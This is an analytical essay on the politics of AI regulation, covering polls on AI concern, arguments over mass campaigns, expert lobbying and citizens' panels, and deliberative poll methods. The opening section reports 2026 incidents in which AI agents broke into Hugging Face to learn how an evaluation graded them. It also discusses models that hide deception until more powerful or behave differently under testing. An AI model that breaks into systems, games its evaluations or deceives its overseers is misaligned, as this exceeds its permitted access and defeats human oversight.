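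Alarm also grew after a series of incidents at AI labs in 2026. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the companies had built faulty test environments, not that the models had outsmarted them, and that cybersecurity standards already years old could have prevented the failures. On this account, the incidents reflect the companies' carelessness more than any frightening ability in the models. None of this evidence measures how much of the public's worry comes from advocates or executives and how much from events.

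### When the first harm may not be small

A company can fix a biased hiring tool after the first lawsuit, but MIRI and other campaigners warn that losing control of AI might allow no second attempt. In that case, Thierer's "concrete, near-term threat" might become visible only when it is too late to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. They say a robot that robbed a store because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be sent back for repair. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they consider deception an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. Their argument is less reassuring given that Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

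In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the 2026 incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", the view that warnings will come while the damage is still small. They write that the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit AI safety advocates with keeping up the pressure on companies. The incidents do support their view, but the evidence is limited because clumsy agents are the easiest to catch, and a more capable agent might leave fewer traces.

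In the same essay, they revise their position, saying they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. This is a substantial change from their 2025 guide, which located AI's risks in deployment rather than development, although they maintain that the framework as a whole has held up. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

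The change also matters for Thierer and FREOPP. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models in these incidents had not been released, so rules about commercial use would not have applied. Courts could make a company pay for a break-in afterward, but that is different from requiring it to secure the test beforehand. If Thallam is right that old standards would have been enough, lawmakers could have required them without predicting anything about future AI.

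Officials can also estimate the cost of an AI disaster before one happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates could show whether an AI company would be able to pay for the damage, and so whether liability is an adequate safeguard. They would not show how likely those disasters are, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main doubt about such calculations.

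Responding as evidence arrives also requires a government that is ready to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has done little to build resilience and has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. The 2025 guide says that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, and a policy of learning from small mistakes is poorly suited to that kind of error.

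## The case for experts and citizens' panels over mass campaigns

Some people who want frontier AI rules before a disaster do not want a mass movement to demand them. Many of them would rather have specialists work quietly with officials, because they consider the rules technical and expect publicity to bring partisan fights and badly written law. Supporters of citizens' panels worry instead that polls and marches mainly reflect first impressions, because most voters have never had a reason to study AI. They want a small group, usually drawn by lot, to study the issue and speak for the public.

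### The trouble with building a movement

The fullest argument against mass campaigns is Leicht's September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht, who writes about AI politics, points out that specialists keep changing their minds about which rules would help. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around limits on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, he thinks its demand would be unworkable today. A few experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but members of a large movement tend to see a change of goal as a betrayal. However, experts can also write rules that become outdated. The EU AI Act, which specialists largely shaped, uses the same 10^25 figure to identify the models it treats as riskiest.

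A movement also needs a way to tell whether it is succeeding. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht therefore expects members to drift toward related causes that are easier to explain, such as inequality or dislike of technology companies. The groups now angry about AI also have little in common. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of data centers and researchers who write about the singularity. Party division is another danger. Even a supporter of broad coalitions, writing in *The current AI strategic landscape*, thinks AI is almost inevitably becoming a dispute between left and right.

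Leicht's other concern is credibility. He credits real popular opposition with persuading 99 senators to reject the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. If safety groups had organized that opposition, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have called it fake. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already trace the funding of AI safety groups and dismiss much of the advice they can link to big donors. Protesters' mistakes could also harm researchers whom the public cannot tell apart from them.

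Leicht concedes a good deal to the campaigners with this example, because it means public opinion won one of the few recent victories for AI rules. He objects to organizing that opinion around safety in general, and would prefer narrow groups that speak for people with a definite stake. His model is Encode, a youth organization that made progress by working on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could do the same for copyright, and unions for jobs.

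### Working quietly with officials

*The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes how experts work with policymakers. Charbel-Raphael co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and estimates that 70% of its work is invisible to outsiders, mainly private memos and letters to a single policymaker. Newcomers often deliver an urgent warning to a ministry official regardless of what the official needs, a style he calls "the bazooka". He now prefers to find out what the official is working on that month and help with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophe. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to Charbel-Raphael's real concern, and by then trusts him enough to listen.

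He thinks the bazooka is acceptable in a parliament with hundreds of members, where one bad meeting does little harm. In a government where three or four people matter and all know one another, a bad meeting can end the relationship. France makes most of its AI decisions in the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries, so he would rather brief two or three people there than copy ControlAI's work with British legislators.

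Experts can secure specific changes to policy documents. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI that covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave. CeSIA objected and drafted the missing section. It also helped add questions about whistleblowers and risk thresholds to a G7 questionnaire for AI companies. Charbel-Raphael thinks campaigners who want a moratorium sometimes neglect modest measures like these, which have a serious chance of passing.

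Expert work can also influence policy when AI has low salience. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends, as one strategy, treating politicians' interest in AI safety as fixed and designing proposals that also serve their other goals. Such proposals don't depend on AI rising from 29th place in issue rankings.

But companies can write private memos too, and they can pay more people to do it. Political scientists have long suspected that organized business does best when the public is not watching. Charbel-Raphael gives an example from Brussels, where the European Commission's AI Office first planned to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI with industry alone. Someone persuaded the office to include civil society, but few outsiders would have noticed if it had kept to its original plan.

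Advisers can also lose their access when an election changes who holds office. An adviser who offers only what officials already find acceptable may change very little. CeSIA counts how often official documents cite its recommendations, but Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they were already comfortable with. On that view, campaigners do the harder work of making new ideas acceptable.

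Charbel-Raphael accepts some of this. An earlier draft of his essay said the general public has no power, but he has since withdrawn the claim in that form. He now says public concern did more than expert advice to put child safety at the top of AI policy in several countries. CeSIA's own poll found nine-to-one support in France for AI red lines, and he uses it to tell advisers they can back a measure without political risk. Quiet work therefore depends more on public opinion than it appears to.

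### Colorado's closed-door rewrite

In Colorado, private negotiation produced a law after open politics had failed. Governor Jared Polis reluctantly signed an AI law in May 2024, and The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes a two-year stalemate over the issue. A special legislative session in August 2025 also failed to settle it, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). That October, Polis brought together industry representatives and experts on civil rights and privacy, who met out of public view. In March 2026 they agreed unanimously on a replacement for the 2024 law.

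Their plan became the basis of a new, narrower law, SB 26-189, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Civil rights and privacy experts agreed to it, so it is hard to call this a simple victory for lobbyists. But the experts were bargaining while a federal lawsuit challenged the old law, and they may have accepted less than they wanted in order to keep something.

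The law is also an imperfect guide to frontier AI because it deals with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a home. Many people outside the industry understand discrimination, but a few companies hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced models. An official negotiating rules for those models would depend more on what the companies chose to disclose.

### How a deliberative poll works

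In the same month that Polis convened his group, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll of ordinary people on the same Colorado law. This kind of poll estimates what people would think after learning about an issue and discussing it, rather than recording what they think now. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that the method suits AI because the policy is so complex and changes so fast that everyday views are hard to capture. She also objects to companies setting such rules behind closed doors.

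A full deliberative poll has seven steps.

1. Organizers recruit a random sample of the population and assign some of its members, also at random, to a comparison group that will not deliberate.
2. Both groups answer the same survey.
3. The deliberating group receives a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside reviewers often check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups.
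5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in a session for everyone. Participants may then return to their small groups for another topic.
6. Both groups answer the survey again.
7. Researchers subtract the comparison group's change from the deliberating group's change.

If support for a rule rises by 12 points among those who deliberated and by 4 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect of taking part is 8 points, because the other 4 probably came from the news or from answering the survey twice. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied three online polls that used Stanford's platform, but it could not make this comparison for one of them, which had no comparison group. The platform's software moderates rooms of typically 5 to 12 people, who draft, edit and rank questions for the experts.

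The subtraction measures the effect of the whole process, so it cannot show how much people learned from the briefing and how much from one another. If the briefing is slanted, the result will be too.

### What panels have found, and who used it

For the Colorado law, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with comparison groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in work, healthcare and housing, and who should be legally responsible for it. A percentage based on only 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so only a large difference in the Colorado group would be meaningful. Colorado lawmakers based their new bill on the plan from the governor's working group.

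Technology companies have paid more attention to the method, particularly for AI agents. Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum in October 2024 with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and a comparison group of about 1,000. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the center that houses the lab, reports that participants considered 19 proposals and preferred agents that ask before remembering personal details and are open about the tasks they carry out.

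Deliberation made many participants warmer toward AI. In several countries, people saw considerably more benefit in it afterward, and in Turkey the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. More people agreed that agents help with creativity, and fewer agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. However, support fell for the claim that AI will make people less lonely. Participants understood some facts better but still struggled with technical points such as hallucinations, the false or nonsensical output that models sometimes produce.

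In a separate experiment by Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, summarized on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, people also became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after learning about concrete cases. These results give reason to doubt that informed citizens will want to stop AI. They are much weaker evidence about views on superintelligence, because people can like a helpful assistant and still oppose building something that could outthink everyone.

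In November 2025 six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, took part in a joint forum with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but grew more open to these if a person had to approve the final action. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, similarly reports that about eight in ten of more than a thousand people preferred agents that ask permission, even if they work more slowly. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results are not fully independent, because the nonprofit helped vet the forum's briefing and contributed its own findings to it.

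The choice of questions limited what the companies could learn. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build more powerful agents at all. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's advance notice, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, promised that the forum would "improve product market fit", which is a reasonable aim for market research. Meta calls public consultation important but does not commit to acting on the answers.

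Governments have convened panels too. For its 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random for a panel that first met that February (Agence Europe, *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The panel's report, which the Belgian presidency published in 2024 as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, contains nine key messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them. The panel produced a shared vision but, unlike a deliberative poll, did not measure changes of opinion.

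The panel had little chance of affecting the EU AI Act. *The public needs input, and consensus, on how they should shape AI* recounts that the panel began a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the law, and that its task was to imagine Europe's future with AI, not to discuss particular legislation. Press Club Brussels Europe noted afterward that the Act still did not fully address the citizens' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment. Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry that organized the panel, said the vision would "inspire" the European Commission and the Belgian government, which would not require either to change anything.

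A Swiss assembly in November 2025 shows how hard it is to recruit a cross-section of the public. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers, based at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. In response, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them said they could attend for four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organizers weighted the final draw of 40 people to correct for both differences, but the correction worked better for education than for politics.

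The 40 participants chose their own five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research. The funding proposal suited the host, a research center, although citizens might well have wanted it on their own. In the earlier questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly did not choose this as one of its five issues, but it did ask for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself.

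### An AI constitution by public vote

The exercise that came closest to giving people direct influence over an AI model took place in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. Participants voted on short statements or added their own, rather than taking part in a deliberative poll. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports 1,127 contributed statements and 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, then kept statements that had enough support in both opinion groups the software identified.

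About half the concepts and values in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each version and found that the model trained on the public one showed slightly but clearly less bias across nine social categories and was about as helpful as the other.

Anthropic was unusually frank about how many choices it made in the process. It accepted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because participants in a pilot had submitted off-topic statements. This screening solved that problem but excluded much of the less informed public that panels are supposed to include.

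Anthropic's experiment had shown that public input was feasible, but the company was still free to ignore it. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does not mention the experiment. Abiri, a law professor, considers the document thoughtful and transparent but argues that publishing rules does not give the public any authority over them.

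### Giving a panel something to decide

Advocates of panels know that most panels' decisions are not binding. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore criticizes AI companies for running pilots and failing to follow through. In 2023 she advised an OpenAI program that funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public input, and she says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She objects equally to protecting members of the public from AI without consulting them and to mobilizing them behind a plan made by others.

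Landemore's own plan starts with AI companies using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could yield a draft statement within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, citizens' assemblies and referendums would follow, and then a global assembly. Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models summarizing their answers have values of their own. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not end up owning the process. Until then, the firms that the rules should restrain would be collecting and summarizing the public's views.

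A smaller role for citizens' assemblies might be easier to secure. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would ask assemblies in advance which risks society is willing to bear and what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would diagnose a failing system, and officials would respond within those limits. An assembly could later judge whether the response was legitimate. This division makes sense because how much risk to accept is partly a question of values, on which machine learning researchers have no special authority.

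A citizens' panel would still need a government willing to accept the limits it recommends. One precedent is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizens' board helped set local rules for gene research in the 1970s. Financial News' *Committee for Basic Society Launches Public Deliberation* (2026) reports that a South Korean presidential committee convened 200 citizens in September 2026 to discuss society in the age of AI, with policy proposals due that November. In June, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government would find it harder to shelve a panel's results if it officially committed, before the panel met, to answer each recommendation in public.

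Campaigners can reply that politicians have little reason to make such a commitment unless voters demand it. Neither a panel of 60 people nor a well-written memo can threaten a politician's seat. Panels could still help a campaign by showing that people who have studied a rule support it, and deliberation might eventually reach many more voters. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated online discussion could spread some of the benefits of deliberation beyond small panels. If so, deliberation would itself become a form of public education.

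Campaigners, advocates of expert work and advocates of panels disagree about different steps on the way from public understanding to early law.

| Step | Mass campaigns | Quiet expert work | Citizens' panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hold real views about AI | Accept that people want AI slowed; doubt that most know of extinction risk | Accept for general support; doubt for specific rules | Doubt, until people have studied the issue |
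| Education can improve or change those views | Accept | Unnecessary for the public; officials need it | Accept, with time and balanced material |
| The views affect votes | Accept, if AI becomes salient enough | Mostly unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Votes affect law | Accept, with organized pressure | Doubt that mass pressure produces useful law | Unnecessary if officials commit to acting on the findings |
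| The law comes before the harm | Accept, though some expect to need a warning shot | Accept | Accept for limits set in advance; doubt during an emergency |

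## How people form their views of AI and how firm those views are

Campaigners mostly assume that people hold real views about AI, while advocates of citizens' panels doubt it. Pollsters can help settle the disagreement by asking the same question more than once and in more than one way. An opinion formed over years of using AI at work will probably last longer than one formed by reading an alarming headline.

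Most of the evidence on how people form their views of AI is correlational. Researchers ask people what they think of AI and how often they use it, how they vote or whom they trust, and then look for answers that tend to go together. This method cannot show whether people's views of AI came before the habits, politics or trust that go with them.

### Using AI

People who use AI tend to think better of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Topline Report* (2026) covers a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. This is probably both because using AI reassures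 people and because worried people avoid it.

Americans' worry about AI has not fallen as use has spread, which suggests that using AI is not very reassuring. According to NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives dropped from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in June 2026, almost unchanged from 50% a year earlier.

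Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, according to Fox News. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

Use makes even less difference to views on regulation. Among heavy users, 63% told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

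### News, incidents and fiction

Pew's measure of American concern about AI had its biggest jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, rising from 38% to 52%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before the first survey. Over the same months, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026). News coverage and people's own use of ChatGPT are both plausible causes of the rise in concern, and the timing does not show which was responsible.

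A later change in opinion points more clearly to the influence of news. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose 11 points to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. In the same two polls, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who said AI affected their lives "a lot" stayed at 21%, while the share who said "not at all" rose slightly. People who became more pessimistic without noticing more AI in their own lives were probably influenced by the news or by other people.

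News can also change one opinion about AI without changing a related one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center first surveyed its panel in February and March 2026 and interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in the summer. Opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's overall effect on the country barely changed. The center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* notes that during those months protesters rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas stopped issuing permits for large sites. People seem to have reacted to the dispute over data centers rather than turned against AI in general.

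Public expectations of AI in daily life changed little after the incidents of summer 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good, about the same as in March. Fear of losing control of AI could still have grown, since a break-in by AI agents need not change what people expect from AI in their daily lives.

There is little evidence on how fiction shapes people's views of AI. In February 2026 Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots while 8% named robots or something from science fiction. This suggests that more people now think first of ordinary products than of killer robots, though killer robots may never have been the most common answer. The question does not measure fiction's influence, because someone who thinks of chatbots first may still picture a film when a pollster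 asks about human survival.

### Experts, companies and parties

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that some leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026 so that regulation could catch up. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many may have suspected a motive behind the warning, even though a warning from the people selling a product ought to be persuasive. People are similarly wary of rules that companies write. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026), 43% thought such rules would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

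These polls did not vary who gave a warning, so an experiment is needed to find out whether a warning from a scientist or an executive changes anyone's mind.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, as were older, richer and better-educated people. Support had no significant link to trust in technology firms or in government. Occupation made no difference either, which is surprising if much of the demand for regulation comes from people's fear of losing their own jobs.

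Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans were more confident than Democrats. A Republican president had taken office in between and supported faster AI development, so the timing suggests that people followed their party or reacted against the other one. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

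Republicans have not followed President Trump on everything, though. He had publicly resisted slowing AI down, but so far he has not persuaded most Republicans that AI needs less regulation. In Annenberg's panel, 58% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and their opposition to local data centers rose from 39% to 54% in four months. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow reports, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

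### Whether knowing more raises concern

Campaigners tend to assume that people who learn more about AI will worry more, while companies tend to assume they will worry less. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, examined this question using a telephone survey of 1,506 people, conducted for the German government in June 2023. They wrote with European policy in mind, but their data cover only Germany.

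The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows connect answers that help to predict each other. Each answer depends directly only on its "parents", the answers with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a full set of answers is then the product of P(answer | its parents) over all the questions. A computer searched for the diagram that best fitted the survey without using too many arrows. The researchers ruled out some arrows beforehand, such as any from an opinion about AI to a person's age. An arrow does not prove a cause, because something outside the survey may influence both answers.

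One survey analysis compared the influence of different answers using the index Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y), which measures how much the expected value of one answer, Y, varies with another answer, X, as a share of all the variation in Y. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable scored 88% for predicting whether people found the EU's AI rules too strict or too weak. The answers differed less than one might expect from that score. Of people who strongly shared the fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected it.

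Germans who were more interested in AI were more optimistic about it. Among those with no interest, 66% saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 25% of the very interested. But interest was almost unrelated to support for legal requirements for AI, which 90% of the sample favored. Support was slightly higher among people who had recently seen something about AI in the media (92%) than among those who had not (82%).

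Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more in favor of regulating it. The two studies are reasonably consistent, since a person can be hopeful about a technology and still want rules for it. They fit less well with some campaigners' expectation that knowledge will produce alarm. Enthusiasts probably read more about AI to begin with, so neither study shows how a course or a book would affect the views of someone with no prior interest.

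In the United States, self-reported knowledge of AI and worry about it have both risen recently. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, though Gallup did not test their knowledge. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

### Where opinion stands

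Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI in every major poll of 2026, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all concerned |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
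| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | Feeling about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 37% equally concerned and excited, 9% more excited |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026; 1,320 adults | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% negative, 35% equal, 18% positive |
| Gallup | 2026; US adults | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% more harm, 52% equal, 9% more good |

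People can worry that AI might threaten human survival without expecting it to. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative. The same poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

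Most respondents in both polls expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's survey, 71% expected this over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's, 79% expected it over the next ten years. AI would have more time to replace workers over 20 years, so Gallup's higher figure probably reflects how the pollsters asked the question. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it.

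*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. The British and Americans have similar views on regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, which included 2,029 people in Britain in December 2025, support for regulating AI was highest in Britain, the United States and China. It was lowest in India and South Africa, though most people there also favored regulation.

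Worry about losing control of AI has reportedly halved in surveys by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks. Those surveys cannot be measuring the same thing as the American polls, where 73% of people are concerned about human survival, because 73% cannot be half of an earlier share. Seismic must have asked a narrower question, surveyed different people or covered another period. For instance, if people are asked to pick their biggest worries from a list, fewer will pick loss of control when more pick jobs, even if nobody has become less afraid of losing control. The American polls show that worry about control is still common, but not whether it has been steady, because Quinnipiac's and AP-NORC's published results include no earlier answers to those questions.

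### How wording moves the answers

Polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, show how much wording can change people's answers. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes, and its polls found majorities in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll that described a new state agency and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and found 28% in favor and 46% against. Few respondents can have known much about the bill, so they were largely judging the description.

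Even neutral pollsters get different answers when they offer different choices. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, 63% said "too quickly," 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly." The AP-NORC figures seven months later were 64%, 27% and 8%. The last two figures were probably higher because the 16% who told Pew they were not sure would have had to choose an answer in the AP-NORC poll, and few of them would have chosen "too fast." The majority looks solid in both polls, unlike the minority who want faster AI.

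Support for AI rules also shrinks as the question gets more demanding:

- 91% told Quinnipiac that it is very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI. The question mentions no cost.
- 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development.
- 80% told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% preferred speed (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).
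- 59% told Rutgers that AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.
- 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down.

These polls used different samples and dates, so wording does not explain all the differences between them. Gallup's question also asked about maintaining rules, which makes safety sound like the status quo and speed like a risky change. Still, majorities supported every form of regulation listed except a complete stop. Campaigners who cite the 86% as support for a pause may be counting people who wanted something much milder.

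Most voters in the survey that Swartz reported were not swayed by competition with China, the argument that is supposed to change people's minds. Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, put the forced choice to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. The AP-NORC poll let people rate each goal separately and produced a consistent result. Slightly under half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, far fewer than gave that rating to human control. The agreement between the polls is reassuring because a forced choice can exaggerate a preference and separate ratings let people avoid choosing.

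Poll results are less consistent on who should write the rules, and each side of the argument over preemption can cite a poll. *The AI Safety Majority*, AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. But when Annenberg asked that spring who should take the lead, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% were not sure. Many people apparently want Congress to regulate AI and the states to fill in until it does.

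Polls with interested sponsors can still be useful, but the wording of their questions needs careful reading. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which paid for Gallup's trade-off question, exists to strengthen American technology against rivals such as China, yet its poll found that 80% favored keeping safety rules. Pew, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Annenberg do not campaign for or against AI laws, and all find majorities worried about control, the speed of AI or weak regulation. Advocates' polls are less useful for measuring support for particular bills, because a sentence or two of description can decide the result.

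### An experiment with invented laws

Most people would probably say they want AI to be safe, so asking them directly is not very informative. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI whose features varied at random. A proposal could aim at innovation or at safety, put governments or technology firms in charge, and apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

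Participants chose among proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each. Because the proposals' features varied at random, the researchers could calculate how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over all the combinations. The experiment can therefore show that changing a proposal's aim from innovation to safety made people more likely to choose it, but it does not explain how they came to prefer safety.

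That change had an effect of 12 percentage points. People chose the proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The effect was roughly four times that of who was in charge or whether the rules were international, but the gap is much smaller than 80% against 9%. People want safety, but they will accept a proposal aimed at innovation if they like the rest of it, or at least do not mind it. They rated even the less popular features above the middle of the scale.

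The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. The countries differed more on other features. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. The British and Germans wanted international rules, the Chinese wanted national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty to stop superintelligence would most need the consent of China and the United States, and neither public showed a preference for international rules.

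People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, while left or right ideology made no difference. Well-educated, well-paid professionals put somewhat less weight on safety than other people did, and more on government control. Lawmakers who mostly talk to such professionals may underestimate how cautious the rest of the public is.

The invented proposals had no sponsors, party labels or opposing advertisements, so the experiment is a good test of people's preferences when nobody is trying to influence them. It does not reliably show how they would react to a real bill that their own party opposed.

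### The same question, and the same people, over time

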